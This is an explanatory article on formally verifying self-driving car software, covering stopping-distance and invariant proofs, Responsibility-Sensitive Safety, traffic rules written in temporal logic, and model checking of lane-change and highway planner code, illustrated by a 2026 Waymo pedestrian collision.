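# Formal verification of self-driving car software, and how society weighs deaths against financial losses

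## What the software does and what a proof about it would say

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, or a simplified description of one, meets a stated requirement in every case the description covers. It seems well suited to self-driving cars, since software steers and brakes with nobody at the wheel and a mistake can kill. But it is hard to apply to them because much of the software consists of neural networks, which engineers train on data instead of writing line by line, and because the street outside the car is hard to describe mathematically. There is also a social question of whether the public cares less about the safety of this software than about software that can lose money.

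### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near a school in Santa Monica, California, and quickly crossed the street between two stopped vehicles. An empty driverless Jaguar operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was approaching in the opposite lane at 17 mph. The car braked, hit her near its front right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She reported minor injuries. These preliminary facts come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US crash investigator. In a statement quoted by Education Week (2026), Waymo said its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and the car was traveling at under 6 mph when it hit her.

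Several pieces of software had to work between the child's first step and the car's braking, beginning with sensing. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar supplies three-dimensional shape, cameras supply colour and written signs, and radar supplies speed and keeps working in heavy rain or fog. A child behind a tall SUV may be hidden from all three, so in practice the car's reaction time starts when some part of her comes into view.

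The perception software then turns the raw data into a list of objects, lanes and distances. The girl becomes an entry with a label, a position and a speed, and the software may first create that entry when little more than her head is visible above a car bonnet. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a neural network that merges the three kinds of sensor data over time. The network produces the list of objects and also "embeddings", long rows of numbers that later networks can use but that have no fixed human meaning.

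Prediction estimates where each object will go next. The difficulty here is predicting whether she will stop at the edge of the parked car or keep running. The planner uses that estimate to choose a manoeuvre (carry on, swerve or brake) and a path. Waymo uses a single network both to predict the behaviour of other road users and to generate candidate paths for the car.

The controller comes last and turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Waymo's is private, but Autoware, an open-source driving platform, shows how one can work. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, describes the path as a series of waypoints, each with a position, a heading and a speed. The controller picks a waypoint, works out the steering angle from the arc that joins the car to it, and sets the acceleration from the difference between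 the current and target speeds. Ishii gives the default time step as 0.03 seconds, and a car at 17 mph travels about 23 centimetres in that time. The sensors then measure a slightly different scene and the process repeats. Engineers call this cycle, in which sensing leads to action and the action changes what the car senses next, the closed loop.

### Hand-written code, neural networks and the boundary between them

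In the version Ishii studied, Autoware's controller is ordinary hand-written code. It steers using geometry and controls speed with a textbook formula that corrects for the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Perception, by contrast, relies mostly on neural networks, because nobody has managed to write rules that reliably identify a child in an image.

Neural networks have been taking over more of the steps between sensing and steering. Waymo says that early developers used separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, and that it has since merged many such modules into fewer, larger networks. An end-to-end system goes further and uses one network to turn raw sensor data into driving commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies using that approach. Waymo has explored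 a similar one, though. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes EMMA, a Waymo research model that maps camera data directly to planned paths.

These boundaries matter a good deal for a proof. If perception passes the planner a list of objects, an engineer can prove a conditional statement ("if every position on the list is right to within a metre, the planner leaves enough room") and study the errors in the list separately. Without the list, the statement has to start from pixels, and nobody has a mathematical definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Methods for proving facts about neural networks exist, but they are very hard to apply to camera images.

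Waymo's compromise is to train its networks together as one system but have them produce explicit objects and road layouts. A separate onboard layer then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems cannot meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios observed that strict standards of this kind favour the firm with the longest head start. Waymo describes the checking layer as AI-based too, so a proof about it would probably face some of the same difficulties as a proof about the networks.

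Verification is also harder because a car contains components from several companies, some of them competitors. *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving* (Burgio, Ferrando and Villani, 2024) notes that certifiers may have to assess parts whose internal workings the makers do not disclose.

### Specification, model and proof

Every formal proof about a car needs a specification, which states precisely what the system must or must not do, and a model, which is a simplified mathematical description of the car, its software or its surroundings. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the traditional task as

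$$E, M \models P$$

which reads: in environment *E*, system *M* satisfies property *P*. For a self-driving car *M* is the car, and *E* is the traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings around it. Whatever *E* contains is an assumption, and the proof holds only where the assumption does.

Take the requirement "the car always stops before the obstacle". As a specification it becomes: the distance between the front bumper and the obstacle never reaches zero. A very small model will do. The car travels in a straight line at speed *v* towards something that stands still. Once the obstacle is on perception's list, the car carries on at the same speed for at most *τ* seconds while the software reacts, and then slows at a rate of at least *b*. It covers at most *vτ* while reacting and at most *v*²/2*b* while braking, so the distance it needs is at most

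$$d_{stop} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

If the obstacle enters the list at any greater distance, the car stops short of it. This completes the proof, and because the algebra covers every speed, nobody has to test particular ones. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, for example, a car travelling at 17 mph, or 7.6 metres per second, needs about 6.4 metres to stop.

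The original requirement contained no condition about where the obstacle first appears. The algebra forced it in. Without that condition the requirement is false of every moving car ever built, since a child can step out one metre ahead. So a collision like the one in Santa Monica could happen to a car with a flawless proof of this kind, if the child came into view inside the stopping distance. (The NTSB's preliminary account does not give that distance.)

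An engineer who wants the proof to cover the child has to set a stricter requirement, for instance that the car pass a row of stopped vehicles slowly enough to stop within whatever gap its sensors can cover. With the same rough numbers, a car that must stop within three metres can drive no faster than about 10.5 mph. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, recorded other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles near the crash. Somebody must judge whether those facts should lower a car's speed, and by how much, before any proving starts.

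### How a correct proof can mislead

The specification may be wrong. A car that never moves, for example, meets the requirement to stop before an obstacle, so researchers usually pair a safety property (nothing bad ever happens) with a liveness property (something good eventually does). Ishii proved both for a model of Autoware's controller, showing that the car stays within set bounds of its planned path and reaches the waypoint. Even a specification with both properties can omit hazards. The stopping requirement does not cover a child who runs into the side of the car, or a driver behind who may not brake in time.

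A model can also differ from the car. Halve the braking rate to 3.5 metres per second squared, as a slippery road might, and the stopping distance at 17 mph rises from 6.4 metres to about 10.5. The proof is still valid mathematics, but it describes a car on a dry road. Professional models simplify too. Ishii starts from what engineers call the kinematic bicycle model:

$$X' = v\cos\psi, \quad Y' = v\sin\psi, \quad \psi' = \frac{v}{L}\tan\delta, \quad v' = a$$

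Here *X* and *Y* give the car's position, *ψ* its heading, *δ* the steering angle, *a* the commanded acceleration and *L* the distance between the axles. The equations treat the car as having one front and one rear wheel, and assume that the tyres never slip and that the car reaches any commanded acceleration instantly. This model was still too complicated to use easily in the proof software, so Ishii proved the properties of an even simpler one and then checked in simulation how closely the real code followed it.

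Failed assumptions about perception are the most worrying for a car. Suppose the car needs 6.4 metres to stop, and the list puts an obstacle at seven metres when it is actually at six. The car appears to have enough room but hits the obstacle. If the obstacle is missing from the list, the proof does not apply.

The usual remedy is to write the assumption into a contract. *Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, 2021) defines a contract as a specification of what a component may assume about its surroundings and what it must deliver if those assumptions hold. A perception contract sets a bound on how far perception's estimates may differ from the truth. If the bound is one metre, the car brakes a metre earlier and the stopping proof holds again. Someone must still show, by means other than the algebra of braking, that the error never exceeds a metre.

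*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes guarantees weaker than "always", such as a proven upper limit on the probability that a system breaks its specification. A limit like this may be a more realistic aim for perception, which will sometimes be wrong, but it too holds only relative to a model of the world.

### What testing adds

Testing runs the software on chosen cases and records what happens. In *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) repeat a 1969 remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra that testing "shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". The remark is fair, but finding bugs is very useful. Tests can also be run on the actual software, including perception, which is mostly not yet possible with proofs.

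Fremont and colleagues, for example, wrote a short program describing a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car and hesitates for between one and three seconds. A tool drew more than 1,000 variations from that description and ran an actual driving system through them in simulation. This turned up several dozen safety violations that no stopping-distance formula would have found. The team then tried a selection of the cases on a test track, with a real car and a robotic dummy, and got several unsafe runs and one collision.

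The same exercise shows the limits of testing. A thousand runs sample only a thousand of the infinitely many hesitation times between one and three seconds. The simulated and real cars behaved broadly alike but followed noticeably different paths. Simulation, like proof, depends on a model. Driving on public roads avoids that problem and shows how often crashes happen, but it cannot rule out a failure that has not yet occurred.

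Azaiez and colleagues found 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 that applied formal methods to autonomous robots, including cars. Of these, 130 used model checking, in which a computer works through the possible states of a model, and 18 used theorem proving, as in the braking example. Only 31 of the 181 papers applied formal methods to a component built on machine learning or similar techniques.

### Where the car is allowed to drive

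A car's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to drive itself. No developer tries to prove or test a car for every road on Earth. SAE International, the engineering standards body, uses the domain to define its levels of automation. At Level 4, a car does all the driving and must reach a safe stop without human help, but only within restricted areas or conditions. In a proof, the domain supplies much of *E*. Fremont and colleagues stress that verification can guarantee safety only inside the domain. They want a runtime monitor, a program that checks during driving whether the car is still within the domain, and a safe fallback for when it is about to leave.

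The domain can shrink suddenly, as it did on 11 November 2026, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of Waymo's cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped using freeways in all five areas where it had offered them, which were the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A proof that assumed the road ahead was open to traffic would have stayed correct while the cars drove into the closure, because recognising a closure is a task for perception.

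Driverless cars carry passengers on ordinary streets in a fair number of cities. Paoletto puts Waymo in 15 US cities, while Aguilar Prieto counts 13 operating areas. Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, began taking paying passengers in parts of Austin in early September, according to Huxiu's *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026). Citing Baidu's quarterly results, 杨 (2026) reports in *百度Q3财报* that the company's Apollo Go runs fully driverless services in Shenzhen and Dubai and had some presence in 30 cities by October. That figure includes places such as London where it is only testing. Pony.ai and Toyota opened a jointly developed Level 4 service to the public in Guangzhou on 16 November, according to Monika (2026), in *Pony.ai, Toyota launch public L4 service with Gen-7 bZ4X Robotaxi in Guangzhou*.

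### Three meanings of public concern

With strangers now riding in these cars and walking in front of them, the social question has some weight. The claim is that the public cares less about whether driving software is safe than about whether software that can lose money works properly. "Cares" is too loose a word to test, and it covers at least three things that researchers can measure separately:

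- What do people say they worry about? Surveys can ask directly, and experiments can make people choose between a risk of death and a risk of financial loss. Both pick up stated worry, which may have little to do with what anyone pays for or votes for.
- Where do companies and researchers spend their verification effort? Budgets, engineers' hours and published proofs are all possible measures. They need careful reading, because a firm may prove things about payment software simply because payment software is easier to prove things about.
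- How do courts and regulators punish failures, and what do they demand before release? Fines, damages, recalls, lost permits and approval rules belong here. So does California's freeway ban, whatever a survey of Californians would have found that week.

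## Proofs about mathematical models of driving

The stopping-distance proof above covers one car that brakes once. Driving software decides many times a second whether to brake or accelerate, and other cars keep moving while it decides. To prove anything about a whole drive, researchers need to describe the software and the cars' motion together, and to make claims about every drive that could follow from a given starting state.

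### Hybrid systems and differential dynamic logic

A controller acts in steps, each time reading the latest data and choosing an acceleration that it keeps until the next reading. The car meanwhile moves continuously, and differential equations describe its motion, with speed as the rate of change of position and acceleration as the rate of change of speed. A system that combines steps with continuous motion is called a hybrid system. A model of driving needs both parts, because steps alone could miss a collision between two readings and equations alone would leave out the controller's decisions.

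Differential dynamic logic, which the computer scientist André Platzer developed, describes a hybrid system as a short program. For a car approaching a stop line it could be

$$(\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant})^*$$

Here "ctrl" picks an acceleration, "plant" moves the car according to the differential equations for at most *ε* seconds, and the star repeats the pair any number of times. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (2025) uses nearly the same example, a car whose Java controller steers it towards a stop sign.

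The logic's main addition is a pair of square brackets. The formula [*α*]*φ* is true in a starting state if *φ* holds in every state that program *α* can reach from there. "After every possible run, no collision" then becomes

$$\text{safe start} \rightarrow [(\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant})^*]\ \text{no collision}$$

This also covers collisions in the middle of a drive, because any moment of a long drive is the end of a shorter one. The program may leave choices open ("any acceleration between full braking and full throttle"), and the claim must hold for all of them. There are infinitely many runs, so a computer cannot try them one by one, and somebody has to find a proof. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the logic's rules. Ishii used it for the model of Autoware's controller.

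### An invariant proof in three steps

Let *p* be the distance to the stop line, *v* the speed, *b* the braking rate the car can always achieve, and *A* its maximum acceleration. The claim is that *p* never falls below zero.

The obvious approach is to show that if the car has not crossed the line before a pass through the loop, it has not crossed it afterwards. This fails. A car one metre short of the line at 20 metres per second has not crossed it, but will do so a twentieth of a second later. The proof needs a stronger condition that the controller can actually maintain, which logicians call an invariant:

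$$\frac{v^2}{2b} \le p$$

In words, the car can still stop in the space it has left. The proof then goes as follows.

1. The invariant is true at the start. Here this is an assumption, since no controller can rescue a car that begins too close and too fast.
2. Each pass through the loop preserves it. If the controller brakes at rate *b*, the remaining distance shrinks at rate *v* and the braking distance shrinks at the same rate, so the spare room stays constant. The controller may accelerate only if the car could still stop after *ε* seconds at full throttle:

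$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + \left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon v\right) \le p$$

3. The invariant implies safety. A braking distance is never negative, so *p* is never negative either.

Because the condition holds at the start and every pass preserves it, it holds after any number of passes. Finding the invariant takes most of the skill. Here one can guess it from physics, but in harder systems experts have spent days on both the guess and the algebra that follows.

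Language models have begun to do some of this work. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 propose proofs, ran them in KeYmaera X, and gave GPT-5 a summary of what went wrong before each new attempt. They tried five problems that KeYmaera X's own automation could not solve, including a train with air brakes and the cooling system of a nuclear plant. GPT-5 proved all five, each within eight runs and $24 of model calls. The cooling problem had taken a human expert three days. A mistake by the language model does little harm, because KeYmaera X rejects faulty proofs. However, KeYmaera X does not check a proof's assumptions against the real car, so it will accept a correct proof that assumes better brakes than the car has.

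### The 2011 cruise control proof

Loos, Platzer and Nistor, in *Adaptive Cruise Control* (2011), extended this method from one car to a whole highway. Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to the car in front. The paper begins with two cars in a lane. The leader may brake at any rate up to *B* or accelerate at any rate up to *A*. The follower may always brake or remain stopped, but may do anything else only if the gap passes a test like the one for the stop line.

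Adding cars brings new dangers. In a long column, each driver reacts a little after the one in front, and the delays can add up to a crash further back. Lane changes are worse. Suppose one car wants to merge ahead of yours while another wants to merge behind it. Either merge would be harmless alone, but you cannot slow down for the first car and speed up for the second at the same time.

Loos and colleagues dealt with these dangers in stages. First they proved that a follower is safe behind every car ahead of it in the lane, however many there are. Next they let cars appear in a lane and vanish from it, which is how a lane change looks from within one lane. A car may appear only where it has a safe gap ahead and leaves one behind. Finally they combined many lanes, counting a car that is changing lanes as present in both. They proved that if every car starts at a safe distance behind the one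 ahead, no two cars ever collide, for any number of cars and lanes.

No amount of simulation could establish that, because a test with 50 cars does not show what happens with 51. The proof also applies to any control software that keeps the car's acceleration within the limits, however it chooses the exact value.

The assumptions are strong, though. The model treats lanes as straight and cars as points that never reverse and that reach any chosen acceleration instantly. When cars brake, they always decelerate at a rate between *b* and *B*. Every car receives accurate data about the car ahead at least once every *ε* seconds. Loos and colleagues left sensor errors, curved lanes and unsynchronised clocks to future work.

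The highway theorem also requires every car to follow the rules, so it doesn't cover human drivers who cut in. *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) notes the same limit in theorem-prover work on car following, which assumed that all vehicles were automated. But the two-car proof in the 2011 result requires only the following car to obey the rules, so a human could be driving the lead car.

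For mixed traffic, researchers more often use reachability analysis. The computer calculates every position the car and its neighbours could reach from the present moment and checks that none of them involves a collision. It can do this while the car drives, which a theorem prover usually cannot because it needs human help.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a set of provable rules for roads shared with people. The three researchers worked at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems. They give the example of a car surrounded by others on a highway. Whatever it does, a neighbouring car can swerve into it, and it could rule this out only by staying off the road. They therefore set out to prove that a car never causes a crash, rather than that it is never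 in one.

The idea of causing a crash in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) comes from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS turns this duty into five rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, take care where you cannot see far, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another. Each rule then needs a mathematical version.

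For the first rule, imagine a rear car at speed *v_r* following a front car at speed *v_f*. The front car suddenly brakes at its limit *B* and travels *v_f*²/2*B* before it stops. The rear car takes *ρ* seconds to respond, and in the worst case it is accelerating at rate *a* the whole time. It covers *v_r ρ* + ½*aρ*² and reaches a speed of *v_r* + *aρ*. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The gap has to make up the difference between the two distances:

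$$d_{min} = \max\left\{0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}\right\}$$

Under the proof's assumption that *b* is smaller than *B*, the cars cannot touch partway through and still come to rest in the right order. Once their speeds are equal, the front car is slower from then on and the gap only shrinks, so the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

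Loos and colleagues had published the same formula six years earlier in a different form. You get it by multiplying out the test that the following car in their model must pass before accelerating.

Put both cars at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph. Let the response time be 0.5 seconds, the rear car's acceleration up to 3 metres per second squared, its braking at least 4 and the front car's braking at most 8. Then

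$$d_{min} = 10 + 0.375 + \frac{21.5^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} \approx 43.2 \text{ metres}$$

That is a gap of a little over two seconds. When the gap is smaller, the situation is classed as dangerous under RSS and the rear car must make a "proper response". After at most *ρ* seconds, it must brake at a rate of at least *b* until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A rear-end crash can only happen during a dangerous period, and the formula guarantees that a car that responds properly gets through each such period without one. By induction over these periods, it never hits the car in front. Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that the rule is appealing because it reduces a question about the future to a condition the car can check now.

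### What the parameters do

The distance depends strongly on numbers that somebody has to choose.

| Change to the worked example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 43.2 m |
| Own braking at least 6 m/s² | 23.9 m |
| Own braking at least 2 m/s² | 100.9 m |
| Response time 1 second | 62.6 m |
| Front car's braking up to 10 m/s² | 48.2 m |

Suppose an engineer enters 6 metres per second squared for the car's own braking, but worn tyres limit it to 4. The car follows at 24 metres, as the formula allows. In the worst case, it hits the stopped car in front at about 12 metres per second, or 28 mph. The theorem is still true, because it assumes the car can brake at the rate the engineer entered.

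Cautious values also cause problems, because they lengthen the required gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that with no limit on how hard the front car can brake, the formula treats every moving car as if it stood still. In the worked example, this increases the gap to 68 metres, and other drivers would keep moving into it. The researchers want regulators to set the values. Hasuo cites one published set with a response time of 0.3 seconds and acceleration of up to 2 metres per second squared, which reduces the gap in the example to about 34 metres.

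In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found that a car could not estimate these numbers very well. (Weast worked at Intel, which by then owned Mobileye and paid for the research.) Braking depends on tyres, slope, curvature, brake temperature and the road surface under each wheel. How hard the front car can brake also depends on things nobody behind it can see, including the strength of its driver's leg. For two cars at 25 metres per second, they calculated safe distances from 1.4 metres to 727 metres. The longest is for a car on ice behind one with excellent grip, and a car that always kept that distance would be provably safe but impractical in good weather.

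Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can fail when the rear car has the better brakes, contrary to the proof's assumption, because the two cars can collide partway through braking. In the worked example, if the rear car's braking is 8 and the front car's is 4, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the rear car needs about 2.4 metres. They added a second formula for such cases.

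To handle varying grip, they suggest dividing the operational design domain into many pieces, such as "flat and dry" or "possible ice on a hill", with a separate proof for each. A car would then keep a short gap on dry roads and a long one on ice. The proofs stay exact, but there is still uncertainty about which piece applies. I think this reorganizes the problem more than it solves it, but it is useful because an engineer can then study separately how often the car mistakes ice for dry road.

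Koopman and colleagues report that Intel and Mobileye ran RSS in their test fleet, and *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) lists safety metrics, standards and the assignment of liability among RSS's uses. But each rule covers one kind of situation, and Hasuo warns that there are a huge number of situations. In 2022, most of the existing proofs were also on paper, where human errors can go unnoticed.

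### Traffic law in logic

Keeping a distance is largely a matter of physics. Much of traffic law is not, and researchers who want to prove that a car obeys it must first rewrite it. They mostly use temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("at all times") and U ("until") to ordinary logic. Mehdipour and colleagues give this example:

$$G(\text{pedestrian on road} \rightarrow (\text{slow down}\ U\ \text{pedestrian on sidewalk}))$$

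Some versions of the logic add deadlines, and others measure how narrowly a car kept a rule or how badly it broke one.

Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, a team of computer scientists and lawyers, did this for part of Germany's rule on overtaking. Under that rule a driver who pulls out must not endanger anyone behind. The lawyers found that courts allow the driver behind to be slowed down, provided there is room to do it safely. The team therefore replaced "endangered" with a calculable safe distance:

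$$G(\text{begin overtaking} \rightarrow \text{safe distance to the rear})$$

They still had to define when overtaking begins, and chose the moment the car's outline touches the lane divider. Then they wrote a program that decides whether a distance is safe, and used Isabelle, another theorem prover, to prove the program correct in every case their model covers.

When the researchers checked an overtaking manoeuvre from an existing planner, it passed every rule except one. German law requires drivers to return to the right lane "as soon as possible", which the researchers had translated as moving back exactly when there is room. The planner waited longer. A human driver who did the same would hardly expect a fine, so the translation may be too strict. A logic with deadlines could allow a short delay, but someone would have to set the limit.

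Other rules are even less precise. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (2021) discusses the British Highway Code, which tells drivers to overtake "only when it is safe and legal to do so". Many of the Code's clauses advise drivers on how to make decisions, and compliance with that advice is hard to check from a car's position and speed.

Traffic rules also leave out facts that every driver knows. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) collects 20 rules that German courts derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. One rule forbids using the oncoming lane to overtake where there is such a line. A version in logic must add that the line separates two lanes and that traffic in the other lane travels in the opposite direction. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly when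 instructed to spell out the scene first, and 12 when it worked directly from the wording and examples. Newer models may well do better, but translating a vague law accurately will not make it more definite.

"Reasonable" is the hardest word to define mathematically. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable care follows social norms, which shift over time and become clearer as courts rule on past accidents. A judge can decide one case after hearing what happened, but a formula has to cover every case in advance, including those no court has seen. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes a similar point about the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving, which depends on what a particular society accepts. RSS replaces the word with numbers such as *ρ* and *B*, which makes a proof possible but leaves whoever sets the numbers to decide what is reasonable.

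Rules can also conflict. A car may have to leave its lane to keep clear of a pedestrian, so its rules need an order of priority, and Mehdipour and colleagues found no consensus on that order. The field also had no complete rulebook when *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) surveyed it. Individual rules are still useful. *SanDRA* (2025), for example, describes a system that checks a language model's driving decisions against a formal version of the German safe-distance rule.

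### The case for provable driving rules

Supporters of these proofs have a good argument from accountability. Rizaldi and Althoff, in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), reason that if a car provably obeys the traffic rules at all times, nobody can hold it responsible for a collision. A theorem about following distance will also be as true in 30 years as it is now, while a record of safe miles is weaker evidence about a car once its planner changes.

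A 2024 forum post, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, combines these ideas into a design. The car's software runs on an operating-system kernel proved free of certain faults. Engineers measure how often the sensors fail. A neural network drives, but a simpler program, proved correct, blocks any action that would break the RSS rules. The post claims only that such a car would have a provable limit on how often it causes crashes, given a model of the world.

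The usual objection is that the proof assumes correct perception and lawful behaviour by everyone else. The post's edits show how much these assumptions exclude. An early sentence said that the cars would only "have" accidents if their sensors were wrong. The author changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out where there is no crosswalk, other illegal acts, and meteors.

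Lawful behaviour is the easier of the two assumptions to relax. The post argues that we call people safe drivers even though someone else could crash into them. That is fair for other motorists but less convincing for children, whom drivers are supposed to expect to do foolish things. A designer can allow for children by making the car pass parked vehicles slowly, as in the earlier stopping example. But Koopman and colleagues point out that traffic would come to a standstill if cars treated every parked vehicle as hiding a child about to jump out. They suggest that the car adjust its caution to the evidence, for example by slowing to a crawl when a ball rolls into the street.

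Perception is a more serious problem, because the software can't keep a safe following distance from a car it hasn't detected. The post treats sensor errors much like hardware faults, with known failure rates and backups. This approach suits a broken lidar better than a neural network, which may fail on every scene of a particular kind. A backup trained on similar data may fail on the same scenes. Measured bounds on perception error can partly address this problem.

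The proof can exclude a crash in which the car perceived the scene correctly and then drove badly. In a collision like the one in Santa Monica, bad driving could include passing the stopped vehicles too fast, but what counts as too fast would depend on how fast someone had assumed a hidden child might run.

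## Proofs and monitors for the code that runs in the car

A programmer who has the right formula for a safe following distance can still write code that gets a plus or minus sign wrong, reads a variable before updating it, or sends a correct command to the wrong module. A proof about the formula will not reveal any of these mistakes. To rule them out, researchers have to prove properties of the program itself, or of a model that closely matches it.

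### One lane-change module and three methods

*Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2019) compares three methods on a lane-change module from Zenuity, a Swedish developer of self-driving software. A planner above the module requests a change to the left, to the right, or no change. In each cycle, the module tracks the manoeuvre's progress, sets the indicator, and sends the direction to a second planner, which works out the path. In one of its states, for example, the code stores the requested direction, clears two flags, and moves to the next state if a lane change has been requested.

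The team checked one requirement, that "the lane change shall always be to the same side as indicated". An earlier study of the module had found a related fault, in which the car could indicate right, look for traffic on the right, and then move left.

Testing can easily miss this kind of fault. Suppose it appears only if the request switches from right to left in one particular cycle. With three possible requests per cycle, there are about 3.5 billion sequences of 20 cycles, and a tester will try very few of them.

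Model checking explores states instead of sequences. A state is the module's current mode together with the value of every variable. The checker begins with the starting state, finds every state that could come next under each possible request, and repeats this for each state it hasn't already visited. The search ends because many of the billions of sequences lead to the same states. If no state breaks the requirement, the model satisfies it however long it runs. If a state does break it, the checker prints the steps that lead there, which engineers call a counterexample.

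Selvaraj and colleagues translated the module's MATLAB code by hand into models for two such tools. For the first tool, Supremica, they represented the requirement with a state that the model enters, and cannot leave, if a lane change finishes on the wrong side. The combined model had about 1.5 million reachable states. Supremica showed in less than a second that the model could reach this state, and gave a counterexample of 43 events. The second model, 250 lines in the specification language TLA+, led to a violation in five steps, each covering more of the code than one Supremica event. In the doctoral thesis *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods*, Selvaraj (2022) reports that reviews and simulation confirmed a real bug in the code.

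Bounded model checking looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. It writes the first *k* steps as one formula and passes it to a solver:

$$I(s_0) \wedge T(s_0, s_1) \wedge \dots \wedge T(s_{k-1}, s_k) \wedge \neg P(s_k)$$

Here *I* is true of the starting states, *T* is true of two states if the second can directly follow the first, and *P* is the requirement. Any solution is a run that breaks the requirement at step *k*. Looking for a solution is often much faster than a full search, but if there is none, the requirement may still fail at a later step. A bounded search of the TLA+ model would have found nothing wrong if it had stopped before reaching the five-step violation.

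Deductive verification works on the source code, one procedure at a time. The programmer gives each procedure a contract, which specifies what must be true when it starts (the precondition) and what will be true when it ends (the postcondition). For the code described above, the precondition is that the module is in state A. The postcondition is that the stored direction equals the request and the module is in state A or B. A tool turns each contract into logical statements and tries to prove them. The tool does not list states one by one, so it can handle variables with a huge range of values.

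For this method the team rewrote the module in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language with its own proof tools. They began with one contract for the whole module, which was not enough, and then added contracts to individual procedures. SPARK proved most of these automatically, but for the one that stated the same-side requirement, it warned only that the postcondition might fail. This could mean that the code was wrong or that SPARK needed more intermediate contracts, and the team could not tell which without a lot more manual work. The model checkers had been much more helpful because they produced counterexamples, which an engineer can replay to see what happens.

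Each method also has its own gaps. A hand-made model can leave out a bug in the code or add one that isn't there. Ordinary programming errors, such as dividing by zero, are also awkward to include in such a model, whereas SPARK looks for them automatically. But a finished SPARK proof would have been about the Ada version of the module, and Zenuity's was in MATLAB. None of the three checks covered the car's motion, or whether the path planner carried out the command it received. Selvaraj and colleagues concluded that no single method could prove even this one module correct.

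### Two crashes in a highway planner

A hand-made model goes out of date whenever a programmer edits the code. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, a 2024 study by König, Heinzemann and colleagues, dealt with this by generating the model automatically. The team studied a planner that Bosch and CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, were developing for highway driving. The planner decides when to accelerate, brake or change lanes. The team checked the part that decides when to move into a faster lane, which is more than 1,000 lines of C++.

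The planner responds to traffic, so the team also had to model the road and the other cars. Their model has three straight lanes. Once a second, every other car may choose any whole-number acceleration from −8 to 6 metres per second squared, and may begin or abandon a lane change. But no car may make a move that leaves the planner's car unable to avoid a crash by staying in its lane and braking at once, at up to 8 metres per second squared. The property to check was that the planner's car never runs into a car in front.

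The model checker found two ways to make the planner fail. In the first, the planner's car is following a second car, which speeds up and starts to pull out of the lane while a third car further ahead brakes hard. The planner tracked only the nearest car ahead in each lane, which was still the second car until it had left the lane completely. Because that car was pulling away, the planner accelerated and hit the third car. Tracking two cars ahead would not solve the problem, because both could pull out and reveal another car braking in front of them. The planner has to keep enough distance to stop for whatever comes into view. In the 2011 cruise control proof by Loos and colleagues, a follower was safe behind every car ahead of it only because all the cars kept safe gaps, which König and colleagues did not assume.

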